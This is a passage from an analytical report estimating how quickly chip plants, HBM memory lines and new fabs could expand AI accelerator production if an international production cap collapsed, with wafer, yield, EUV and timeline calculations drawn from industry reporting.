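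Twelve days later, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had purchase orders and was restarting H200 production (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). Nvidia had still not delivered any of the chips (Semafor, *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China*, 2026).

The figure of 250,000 is weak evidence of how fast a line can switch. Early December to early March is about 13 weeks, but a logic wafer takes at least that long to make, and testing and packaging take about nine more. Nvidia couldn't have made 250,000 finished H200s from blank wafers in that time. It may have used unfinished chips it already had or started earlier than the reports suggest, or the figure may include chips still in production. Nvidia may also have redirected HBM from Blackwell, since the H200 and the B200 use the same type of stack.

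The quantity was also small. Each H200 has one large logic die, so at the yields used above, 250,000 H200s would need about 7,500 wafers, little more than a day of TSMC's estimated 5 nm output. Even the 1.3 million H200s that Chinese firms had ordered beyond Nvidia's stock would need less than a week's output. Nvidia's experience therefore doesn't show what would happen if a government moved most of a plant's wafers to a new product at once.

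It is also unclear what capacity Nvidia moved to Vera Rubin in March. The H200 uses a 5 nm variant and Rubin uses 3 nm, so TSMC couldn't have immediately switched the same line to Rubin wafers. Nvidia may have given up 5 nm wafers and used its influence as a customer to get more 3 nm ones, or it may have moved packaging capacity. IFP says that an outside firm, Amkor, was doing most of the packaging for the Chinese H200s, which makes it less likely that TSMC simply reassigned its own packaging lines.

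The three-month estimate is similarly ambiguous. In *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 production, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, Nenni reposts an account that says Nvidia needs up to three months to reallocate capacity and resume production. If the wafers start only after those three months, the first servers would be ready after about 37 weeks, even with HBM in stock. If the three months include the wafers' time in the plant, the total could be close to 24 weeks. The estimate is also thinly sourced, because all the accounts of the March halt rely on the *Financial Times*, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*.

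Later reports don't show how many H200s TSMC made after the restart. In August, Nvidia had about half a million in stock, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. That is nearly 90,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia could have met all these sales from the chips it had by March.

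The older design also provides less computing power for the same amount of memory. An H200 needs six HBM stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s. IFP estimates that those B200s would have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s. A government short of HBM would therefore want the newest accelerator that its plants could already make.

### What this means for a production cap

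Under an agreement that limited accelerators to a few thousand a year but did not restrict phone chips, the plants that now make accelerator logic would keep running if their owners found other customers. If the agreement collapsed, a government that controlled those plants would already have most of the logic capacity needed for a surge in accelerator production.

At six accelerators per wafer, about a third of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm capacity would be enough to use all the HBM made in late 2025. Closing half the leading-edge plants would therefore still leave more logic capacity than the memory supply could support, and it would greatly harm phone and PC makers. A limit on HBM or packaging would reduce the surge sooner and do less damage to other industries.

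Inspectors could instead watch what the logic plants make, but they would need detailed records from the plants themselves. A similar problem has come up with the January 2026 American rule on H200 exports, which requires a seller to certify that its Chinese orders won't take foundry capacity from American users (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). IFP points out that the seller can't see how TSMC divides its capacity among other customers, and suggests that officials ask TSMC directly for its monthly wafer starts and use of each process. Inspectors enforcing a cap would also need to know which product each wafer was for.

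An agreement could slow a switch by requiring firms to destroy accelerator masks and probe cards. This would delay the switch by only weeks if a government had kept the design files, since it could order new masks and cards. The passage of time might slow a switch more, because over ten years many phone lines would move to newer processes and a 3 nm accelerator design would suit fewer of them. A government might then need a new design, which would add at least a year unless firms had quietly kept one up to date.

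A state could also try to avoid the limits on memory and packaging by making gaming graphics chips, which come from similar logic lines but use ordinary graphics memory and don't need CoWoS. These chips are much worse at running the largest AI models because their memory is smaller and slower, but a cap that counted only accelerators with HBM would not include them.

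## Converting ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory

The three largest DRAM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also make HBM. The dies in an HBM stack come from the same kind of production line as the memory in a laptop, so a government that controlled these firms could relieve an HBM shortage by shifting wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Chinese firms make DRAM too, but equipment restrictions limit their expansion, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026).

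### How memory makers build a stack

An ordinary DRAM line prints hundreds of dies on each wafer. The maker then cuts the dies apart, packages them and tests them. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, says chipmaking takes several hundred processing steps on the wafer alone. HBM needs more work than ordinary DRAM at almost every stage.

An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die. An HBM3E stack exchanges data with the accelerator over 1,024 connections and an HBM4 stack over 2,048, and these take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Partway through fabrication, the maker etches narrow holes deep into the silicon and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which will carry signals up and down the stack. An ordinary DRAM wafer already past this point can't become HBM, so only wafers started after a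 conversion are affected by it.

Once the wafer is finished, the maker fixes it to a carrier and grinds down its back until the vias are exposed, which thins the wafer from about three-quarters of a millimetre to a few hundredths. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which manages traffic between the memory and the accelerator. The thin dies warp easily and trap heat. SK Hynix credits its lead in HBM partly to MR-MUF, its method of bonding the dies and filling the gaps between them.

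The maker then has to test the whole stack, because one bad layer can ruin it. If each layer works with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability

stack yield = pⁿ

At 99 percent per layer, 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks work. At 95 percent, only 54 percent do.

HBM4 also makes memory firms more dependent on logic plants. Through HBM3E, they supplied complete stacks themselves. Digital Today reports that HBM4 uses base dies customized for each buyer, which requires involving a foundry (a contract chipmaker). Samsung and Micron make their own base dies, Samsung on its own 4 nm process. A state that controlled only SK Hynix's plants would need base dies from elsewhere to make HBM4, though it could still make HBM3E for Blackwells.

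### Why HBM needs three times the wafer capacity

The extra wafer capacity that HBM needs per gigabyte has two causes, larger dies and lower yields:

wafer penalty = (HBM area per bit ÷ ordinary area per bit) × (ordinary yield ÷ HBM yield)

TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (May 2024) reported that HBM took up 60 percent more wafer area than other DRAM and had yields of 50 to 60 percent. If we assume that ordinary DRAM yields 90 percent, then HBM needs about 2.6 times as much wafer area after accounting for yield (1.6 × 90 ÷ 55, using the midpoint of the HBM yields), with a range of 2.4 to 2.9.

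Later figures from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) provide a separate check on the penalty. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22 percent of the three firms' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9 percent of their bits. That implies a penalty of (22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91), or 2.9. The same calculation for 2025 gives 2.5, though rounding in the shares could move that figure by about 0.3 either way.

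The makers give a slightly higher number. Micron put the ratio at three to one against DDR5 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and said it would rise with future generations. By June 2026, a Micron executive was putting it at "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026). Yields have probably improved since 2024, so growing die size seems to be keeping the ratio up.

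If an HBM3E die covers the 11 × 11 mm that Epoch AI allots to a stack, about 500 fit on a wafer. A twelve-layer stack holds 36 GB, so each die holds 3 GB. At a 55 percent yield, one wafer provides about 830 GB, not enough for three Rubins. One logic wafer provides working dies for more than 18 Rubins, so supplying their memory takes six or seven HBM wafers, or five if HBM yields are now 70 percent.

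### How much capacity the makers converted

None of the three firms publishes how many wafers it uses for HBM. TrendForce's estimates of HBM's share give rough wafer counts if we assume the three together start about 1.5 million DRAM wafers a month.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | HBM wafers per month, if the total stays at 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 5% | 210,000 |
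| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 270,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 330,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 450,000 |

The 2024 wafer share comes from two TrendForce forecasts from May 2024, that HBM would take 35 percent of wafers on advanced DRAM processes and that those processes would account for 40 percent of all DRAM wafers. The 2024 bit share comes from another TrendForce forecast, reported in TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*. In that forecast, TrendForce also expected HBM to reach 10 percent of bits in 2025, but conversion went more slowly.

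A Taiwanese newspaper's projection roughly matches the table. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) reports the newspaper's estimate that cloud companies would use three exabytes (three billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026, which would take the equivalent of nearly 20 percent of world DRAM supply to make. The projection includes GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, so HBM's own share would be a little lower.

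Only some DRAM lines are suitable for conversion, because HBM uses recent DRAM processes. In 2024, only about 40 percent of DRAM wafers were made on processes recent enough to count as advanced. The share has risen since, but a government that tried to convert half of all DRAM wafer production might still run out of suitable lines.

Flash memory plants could also provide cleanroom space. Flash, which keeps data when the power is off, is made in much the same way as DRAM but without the step that makes capacitors. Micron said in its June 2026 earnings call, reposted by Moomoo, that the industry was already moving cleanroom space from flash to DRAM.

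### How long new HBM capacity takes

The three firms haven't said how long it takes to convert a working DRAM line. *SK Hynix to prioritise DDR5 expansion over HBM4 in new production push* (Campbell) says retooling should be much faster than building a plant, but gives no number. Most of the wafer tools can stay. If the extra etching, grinding and stacking tools are ready, the delay is mainly the production cycle of over six months. If they aren't, the delay is much longer. SK Hynix says high-end equipment can take more than a year to arrive when demand is strong.

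There is better evidence for the slower ways of adding capacity.

| Way of adding capacity | Start | First result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a site: SK Hynix's M15X | April 2024, plan announced | First quarter of 2026, first wafers started | 20–23 |
| Buying a plant: Micron's Tongluo | January 2026, deal announced | September 2027 at the earliest, "meaningful" shipments | 20 or more |
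| New site: SK Hynix's Yongin, first phase | February 2025, construction began | First quarter of 2027, cleanroom due to open | 23–25 |
| New plant: Micron's second in Idaho | 2026, construction due to begin | End of 2028, plant due to operate | 24–36 |
| New site: Micron's in New York | Early 2026, construction due to begin | 2030 or later, first supply | 48 or more |

The first result at M15X is only the start of wafer production, and at Yongin it is only an empty cleanroom, so finished HBM comes later at both sites. M15X opened its cleanroom in October 2025 and started wafers three to six months later. The HBM production cycle takes over six months, so the plant's first stacks would have come at least 26 months after the announcement. If Yongin takes as long to go from an open cleanroom to finished stacks, its first HBM would be ready around the end of 2027 or early 2028, about three years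 after construction began. Samsung has been both building new space and converting lines at Pyeongtaek, the site of its P4 plant, according to GII Research's summary of a TrendForce report. There are no comparable dates for P4.

Buying a plant saved Micron less time than one might expect. It bought a building in Taiwan with about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom and began preparing as soon as it announced the deal, but it expects meaningful shipments only from its 2028 fiscal year, according to Micron (2026). By comparison, TSMC planned to start small-scale production at AP8, a packaging plant it had also bought, within about 16 months. However, DRAM takes longer to make than packaging does and needs more complex tools, and "meaningful" shipments are a higher bar than first output.

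Even a new site adds little at first. SK Hynix has ordered tools for about 20,000 wafers a month at Yongin, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). If all those wafers went to HBM, they would supply memory for about 620,000 Rubins a year. SK Hynix aims to double its total wafer capacity within five years, whereas TSMC's CoWoS capacity doubled in less than one year in 2024. A government in a hurry would therefore have to get most of its extra HBM wafers from existing lines.

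Stacking capacity could limit a conversion more than wafers would. SK Hynix is spending 19 trillion won, about $12.5 billion, on a memory packaging plant at Cheongju that it expects to finish building at the end of 2027. Its HBM packaging plant in Indiana should open its cleanroom in late 2028 and begin mass production in the second half of 2029. Micron expects its HBM packaging plant in Singapore to contribute meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027. TrendForce reports that Micron is also converting a chip plant in Taiwan into a packaging line, which suggests it needs stacking capacity badly enough to give up space it could use to make DRAM.

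### Samsung's failed tests

Samsung had wafers, tools and decades of experience, but still took a year and a half to meet Nvidia's standards for the twelve-layer HBM3E stack it developed in February 2024. SK Hynix began mass production of its own that September and Micron followed in early 2025, while Samsung kept failing Nvidia's tests.

In May 2025, Samsung's bare dies reportedly passed Nvidia's tests, but the full package still had to be tested. The following month Samsung failed for the third time, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025). The head of Samsung's chip division had already ordered engineers to rework the DRAM die, TrendForce reports. Samsung passed in September 2025. That was 19 months after development according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification*, and 18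 according to RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips*, which adds that Samsung had to fix problems with the stacks' performance and heat. By then Samsung was Nvidia's third supplier, so its first shipments were likely to be small.

Nineteen months is probably too long an estimate for a breakout, though. Samsung was supplying HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom throughout this period, so its stacks were good enough for some accelerators. A desperate government could accept slower or hotter memory, throw away more bad stacks, or keep making a version that had already passed. A firm that had never made HBM, or had lost its engineers during a long production cap, would have a harder time than Samsung.

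Samsung also recovered quickly. It began mass-producing HBM4 in February 2026, and four months later its HBM4 revenue had passed $1 billion, reportedly an industry first. SK Hynix's HBM4 was late this time, with meaningful volume expected only in the third quarter.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, DRAM makers had almost run out of inventory, according to TrendForce. AI companies wanted ordinary memory for their servers as well as HBM, and they were willing to pay more than phone and PC makers. *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026), by the consulting firm IntuitionLabs, compiles TrendForce's later price estimates and retail and spot prices from the press. The table combines these with TrendForce's November forecast.

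| Product and period | Price or change | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM under contract, fourth quarter of 2025 | Up 45–50% on the previous quarter | Forecast |
| Ordinary DRAM under contract, first quarter of 2026 | Up 93–98% | Estimate of actual prices |
| Ordinary DRAM under contract, third quarter of 2026 | Up 13–18% | Forecast |
| 32 GB DDR5 kit in American shops, third quarter of 2025 to August 2026 | From $110–140 to $402 | Retail prices |
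| 36 GB HBM3E stack, September 2026 | $2,100 on the spot market, $300–400 under long-term contract | Press reports |

If the November forecast was right, contract prices almost tripled in six months. Analysts didn't expect this even in January. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) lists consensus forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 54 percent at Micron, 78 percent at SK Hynix and 116 percent at Samsung over the whole of 2026. The first quarter's increase alone was nearly as large as the Samsung forecast.

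PC makers including Lenovo, Dell and HP told customers to expect prices to rise 15 to 20 percent, and AMD reportedly planned to raise graphics card prices by at least 10 percent. Memory makers did well. Micron's quarterly revenue rose 346 percent from a year earlier, and its profit for that quarter was $28.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Conversion to HBM was only part of the reason ordinary memory prices rose so steeply. HBM's share of wafers was due to rise from 18 to 22 percent between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, which would leave about 5 percent fewer wafers for ordinary memory than if the share had stayed the same. Micron estimated that total DRAM shipments were still growing by about 20 percent a year. Prices also rose because demand from data centres grew even faster and DRAM makers had little spare cleanroom space. Buyers in an American class action allege that SK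 Hynix and two other firms conspired to limit the supply of ordinary DRAM, partly by moving capacity to HBM. SK Hynix says it will defend itself vigorously.

### When ordinary memory became more profitable

In June 2025, SK Hynix was favouring HBM by holding back investment in its newest DRAM process to concentrate on the older one it used for HBM3E and HBM4, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Slows 1c DRAM Investment* (2025). A year later, makers had more incentive to produce ordinary DRAM. They set HBM prices once a year, so these couldn't keep up with ordinary DRAM prices, which change every quarter. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of HBM began to bring in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5 for servers in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling at close to the price of ordinary DRAM even though it cost roughly three times as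 much to make.

Samsung planned to move 30 to 40 percent of the capacity on one of its older DRAM processes to newer ones, which would free about 80,000 wafers a month for general-purpose memory, according to TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules*. That is about 5 percent of the three makers' assumed total. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) cites a Korean press report that in June 2026 SK Hynix was slowing its increase in HBM4 production and upgrading fewer HBM3E lines to HBM4 than planned. SK Hynix wanted more capacity for ordinary DRAM, where analysts expected operating margins to approach 90 percent.

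It isn't clear how much HBM4 the world lost. TrendForce cut its 2026 forecast for SK Hynix from 4.5 to 4 billion gigabits but raised Samsung's from 3.5 to 4 billion, leaving the total at 8 billion, or one exabyte. TrendForce also linked SK Hynix's cut to a delay in mass production, which may have resulted from a technical problem rather than a choice. HBM may soon become more profitable than ordinary memory again, since forecasts of the rise in HBM prices in 2027 range from 50 percent to several-fold.

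Because memory makers can switch lines in both directions, a limit on HBM at early 2026 prices would have cost them little and given phone and PC buyers more memory. But the DRAM lines would have stayed ready to switch back, like the logic lines that make phone chips. A cap would therefore be more effective if it covered the equipment for making vias, thinning wafers and stacking dies, which ordinary DRAM mostly doesn't need.

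### Converting a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers

Suppose a government or group of allies directed all three makers to move another 20 percent of their wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. At the end of 2025, HBM took 18 percent of wafers, and HBM sales were $11.2 billion a quarter, or about three exabytes a year at $15 per gigabyte.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra HBM per year | 3.0 exabytes × 20 ÷ 18 | 3.3 exabytes |
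| Sets of memory for Rubins | ÷ 288 GB | 11.5 million |
| Working accelerators per year | × 90% packaging yield | 10.4 million |

Wafer geometry gives a similar estimate. Twenty percent of 1.5 million wafers a month is 300,000, and at 830 GB each they would provide about three exabytes a year, enough for 9.3 million accelerators. This would roughly double the number of accelerators that HBM could support in late 2025, to around 20 million a year. TSMC's CoWoS lines should be able to package about that many at the end of 2026, so converting more DRAM wouldn't help until packaging grew too. A government could get more accelerators from the same memory by putting less in each one. At 192 GB apiece, the extra HBM would be enough for about 15.6 million, though CoWoS lines couldn't package that many on top of existing production.

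The delay depends mostly on whether the extra stacking capacity already exists. If it does, the first accelerators would reach working servers after about 36 weeks. If the government has to order tools, they might take a year to arrive and three months to install before the full production cycle could begin.

| Extra stacking capacity | First accelerators | Made in first 12 months | Made in first 24 months |
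|---|---|---|---|
| Ready on the first day | About 8 months | 3 million | 13 million |
| Tools still to be ordered | About 23 months | None | About half a million |

These totals assume that the lines reach full output immediately and at normal yields, which is unlikely, so the real numbers would be lower. They also assume that enough logic is available.

HBM already takes 22 percent of memory wafers. Moving another 20 percent of the total to HBM, roughly five times as much as memory makers were due to convert in 2026, would cut the wafers left for ordinary memory by about a quarter. Phone, PC and server makers around the world would feel the shortage within months.

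## Building new leading-edge plants in Taiwan and Arizona

Switching wafers from phone chips to AI chips and converting DRAM lines both use existing plants, so a government can do each only once. Further growth has to come from new plants, which take three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

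### From bare ground to volume production

The table compares TSMC's first 2 nm plant in Kaohsiung, southern Taiwan, with three plants at its Arizona site. Dates from late 2026 onwards are planned.

| Plant | Construction began | First tools | Volume production | Months in total | Months from tools to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, first (2 nm) | About August 2022 | November 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 38–40 | 11–13 |
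| Arizona, first (4 nm) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 42–44 | 22–24 |
| Arizona, second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 55–60 | 7–14 |
| Arizona, third (2 nm) | April 2025 | September 2027 | 2029 | 45–56 | 16–27 |

The early dates for Arizona's first plant come from Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. The tool dates for the second and third plants come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The Kaohsiung dates come from Taiwanese press reports and are less firm. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* gives 2029 for the third Arizona plant, though TSMC has publicly committed only to the end of the decade.

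Arizona's first plant took only about four months longer than Kaohsiung's, but that gap understates Arizona's disadvantage because TSMC was copying a 4 nm process it already ran in Taiwan. Kaohsiung's 2 nm process was new everywhere, and the plant's date depended partly on when the process was ready. Arizona's delays came after the building went up. Workers finished the structure in 15 months and tools arrived five months later, but the first test wafers didn't come out until April 2024 and volume production didn't start until the end of that year.

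TSMC also built more capacity at once in Taiwan than in Arizona. It aimed to start 2 nm production at five plant phases in Taiwan within the process's first year. Tom's Hardware estimates that these would produce about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC (2022) expected its first two Arizona plants together to make just over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month.

TSMC plans to expand capacity for 2 nm and its successor, A16, by 70 percent a year until 2028. Two years of that growth would raise capacity from 90,000 wafers a month to about 260,000 at the end of 2028. The added 170,000 would nearly equal TSMC's entire 3 nm capacity today. A government that had to build from bare ground would get no such growth in its first two years, but by the fourth or fifth year new plants could matter more than any existing capacity it had converted to AI chips.

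### Why Arizona was slower

When TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant in July 2023, it blamed a shortage of workers who could install chipmaking tools, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. C.C. Wei, now its chairman, said in early 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Some chemicals had to come by ship from Taiwan because local suppliers couldn't provide them cheaply.

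These problems don't explain the second plant's long wait, which probably came from TSMC's choice to equip other plants first. TSMC first planned 3 nm production there for 2026, and a page from NIST, a US government agency, later gave 2028. Workers raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves 'topping' milestone on second fab* (2024), and finished the building in 2025, but it had no production tools until late 2026. TrendForce reports that when customers wanted more, Wei said the company would bring production forward by several quarters. The target moved to the second half of 2027.

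If TSMC meets that target, the second plant will go from first tools to volume production in about half the time the first one took. The site now has trained staff and established suppliers, and the first plant's yields match those in Taiwan. TSMC's standard recipes and tool settings should help too. The company says it can transfer 2 nm technology between plants 20 percent faster than it could transfer 3 nm.

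The third plant may be even slower, partly for legal reasons. Taiwan's parliament passed a law in 2025 that stops TSMC from exporting its most advanced process. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, TSMC will be allowed to make A16 and the later versions of 2 nm in America once its next process, A14, is in production in Taiwan, which should happen by late 2028. Taiwan's government could waive this rule in an emergency.

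TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If the plant takes as long as the first one did, volume production will start in mid-2030.

### How many EUV machines a plant needs

A new leading-edge plant also needs EUV machines from ASML. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave the figures for a rough calculation in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Each machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and works about 90 percent of the time. With 730 hours in a month,

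machines per 10,000 wafers a month = (10,000 × 20) ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 730) ≈ 4.1

An industry rule of thumb of 45,000 EUV passes per machine per month gives a requirement of 4.4 machines. Processes with fewer EUV layers, such as 5 nm, need fewer machines.

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. The 2026 figure is over 45 percent higher than 2025's, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of ASML's investor call. ASML must therefore have shipped about 45 machines in 2025.

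Memory makers also need some of these machines. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Rubins takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Together these wafers need about two million EUV passes, including 1.1 million for the 3 nm wafers. The table shows how much capacity a single year's machines would add, first if they all made 3 nm logic and then if ASML divided them in the proportions that accelerators need. The accelerator numbers assume six accelerators per 3 nm wafer.

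| Year | EUV machines | 3 nm wafers a year, all machines on logic | 3 nm wafers a year, with memory's share removed | Accelerators a year, with memory's share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | 6 million |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 8 million |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 3.3 million | 1.8 million | 11 million |

ASML's 2026 output could therefore support about 160,000 extra wafers a month if every machine went to 3 nm logic, a little less than TSMC's current 3 nm capacity. Those machines would keep working in later years, so the additions would accumulate. But Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already in use, about four times what ASML can make in 2026, so installed machines would matter much more than new ones in the first years of a breakout.

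Patel's figures also support the estimate of six accelerators per wafer rather than the 17 that die size alone suggests. At six per wafer, a gigawatt would power 330,000 Rubins at about 3 kilowatts each. At 17, each would have only 1.1 kilowatts, but a Blackwell in a 72-accelerator rack already uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other equipment. The rest of a 3 nm wafer's area must therefore be going to other chips in the system or to waste.

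ASML doesn't publish a standard delivery time. In October it said its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). A new customer without priority might therefore wait two years or more. After building a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, reassembles it and retests it, which Patel says takes many months.

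A government with influence over ASML could get machines sooner, but only by taking ones intended for other buyers. It could also buy ASML's upgrades, which let installed machines process more wafers. Strong demand for these upgrades pushed ASML's service and upgrade revenue above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026. A cap only on the number of EUV machines would not limit this growth in capacity.

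### What money can speed up

Chip plants cost little compared with the hardware they make possible. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calls this a "fab capex overhang". TSMC had spent about $150 billion on plant and equipment in five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three years of that spending. Patel similarly compares the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity, about $50 billion, with the $1.2 billion total cost of the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips.

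In Arizona, TSMC's 2022 plan was to spend about $40 billion on two plants that would make 600,000 wafers a year. If all of those were 3 nm wafers, they would be enough for about 11 gigawatts of Rubins a year, which would go into data centres worth roughly $545 billion. The plants would therefore cost about 7 percent as much as the data centres they supplied in one year. Even if plants now cost three times as much, a government or a large technology company could easily justify paying extra to build them faster.

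More money has already led to faster expansion. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026, about twice its yearly average over the five years covered by the $150 billion. TSMC has also roughly doubled its pace of construction. ASML's plans have grown too. In March, Patel predicted that ASML would make little more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. By July, ASML was considering about 110 for 2028, and in October it was looking for ways to exceed that.

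This growth is still slow compared with that of packaging capacity. Going from 45 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 means doubling about every 28 months, while TSMC's CoWoS capacity has doubled in less than a year. Many of the extra machines will also arrive too late to help in the first two years of a breakout that starts now.

As with packaging, some of the delay comes from chip suppliers' caution. Patel says they have lived through booms and busts, so each builds less than its customers want. An emergency programme with guaranteed orders could probably add more capacity over three or four years than commercial experience suggests.

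Other delays would remain even with unlimited money. Each EUV machine has about 18 mirrors or similar optical parts, mostly from the German firm Zeiss, and a tiny flaw in one can ruin the image. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all highly trained specialists. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML's supply chain includes over ten thousand companies. Doubling output would require more parts from each of them and more trained workers. Once the machines arrive, engineers have to get the plant to make working chips consistently, and customers have to qualify their designs on the new line.

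### Freezing plants or only limiting chips

An agreement that limited AI accelerators but not chip plants would let a state prepare for a surge in production without violating it. The state could construct buildings, take delivery of tools and wait, or it could use the plants to make phone chips. If the agreement froze plant construction, the state could only start building new plants after the agreement collapsed.

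The time this preparation saves depends on whether the state has buildings, tools or both. At Kaohsiung and the first Arizona plant, 20 to 27 months passed between the start of construction and the first tools. Going from tools to volume production takes 7 to 24 months, if the planned date for Arizona's second plant is realistic. The table assumes that newly ordered tools take 12 to 24 months to arrive and that the state orders them on the first day.

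| What the state has when the agreement fails | Months until it can install tools | Months until volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buildings nor tools | 20–27 | 27–51 |
| Tools in storage, no building | 20–27 | 27–51 |
| Finished building, no tools | 12–24 | 19–48 |
| Finished building and tools | 0 | 7–24 |

Stored chipmaking tools save no time without a cleanroom to put them in. An empty cleanroom saves less than a year in most cases, because a state without one could build it while waiting for tools. Having both the tools and the cleanroom saves about two years. Switching a plant that already makes phone chips to AI chips would be faster still.

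A state with two finished buildings and all the necessary tools could process 50,000 wafers a month, the output TSMC planned for its first two Arizona plants. The tools would include about 20 EUV machines, less than a third of ASML's production capacity for 2026. At six accelerators per wafer, the plants could supply the logic chips for 3.6 million accelerators a year. The state would still need enough HBM and packaging for them.

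A freeze would stop the potential surge from growing while the agreement lasted, but it wouldn't reduce the surge that existing plants could provide. Between 250 and 300 EUV machines are in use today. If ASML made 110 a year for five years, that number would roughly triple. This is an upper limit, since phone and PC makers wouldn't pay for that many plants if accelerators were capped. A company would need government funding to keep building at that pace.

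Stopping ASML's deliveries of EUV machines would preserve most of the delay, even if the freeze didn't cover buildings. If ASML cut output to match, it and Zeiss would lose specialists, and a state with an empty building could wait much longer than two years for its first machine.

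## Restarting chip plants and production lines that have stopped

If an agreement closed leading-edge plants instead of only freezing their number, a state that later broke out would have idle plants to restart. No treaty has stopped a leading-edge chip industry for years, so any estimate of how long a restart would take has to rely on partial parallels. These include chip plants that accidents stopped for a few weeks and American nuclear weapons factories that stopped for decades.

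### Stops of a few weeks

In 2021 and 2022 a freeze, a fire and a contaminated material each forced chipmakers to stop production at large plants.

| Plant | Cause | Stopped for | Time from the stop to full output | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Austin | Power cut during a freeze, February 2021 | About a month | 6 weeks to reach 90%, about 10 to reach 100% | 71,000 wafers, about $270–360 million |
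| NXP, two plants in Austin | Power cut during the same freeze | Up to 4 weeks | Not reported | About $100 million in revenue |
| Renesas, Naka (Japan) | Electrical fire, March 2021 | 29 days | 97 days | 23 machines |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, two sites in Japan | Contaminated material, January 2022 | About 2 weeks | Up to 5 months | 13% of flash memory output for the quarter |

The Samsung figures come from SamMobile (2021) and DCD, a data centre magazine. Evertiq reported that TrendForce had first expected that plant to need at least a week. *Samsung Electronics' Texas chip production returns to near-normal levels* (Lee, 2021) reports NXP's loss.

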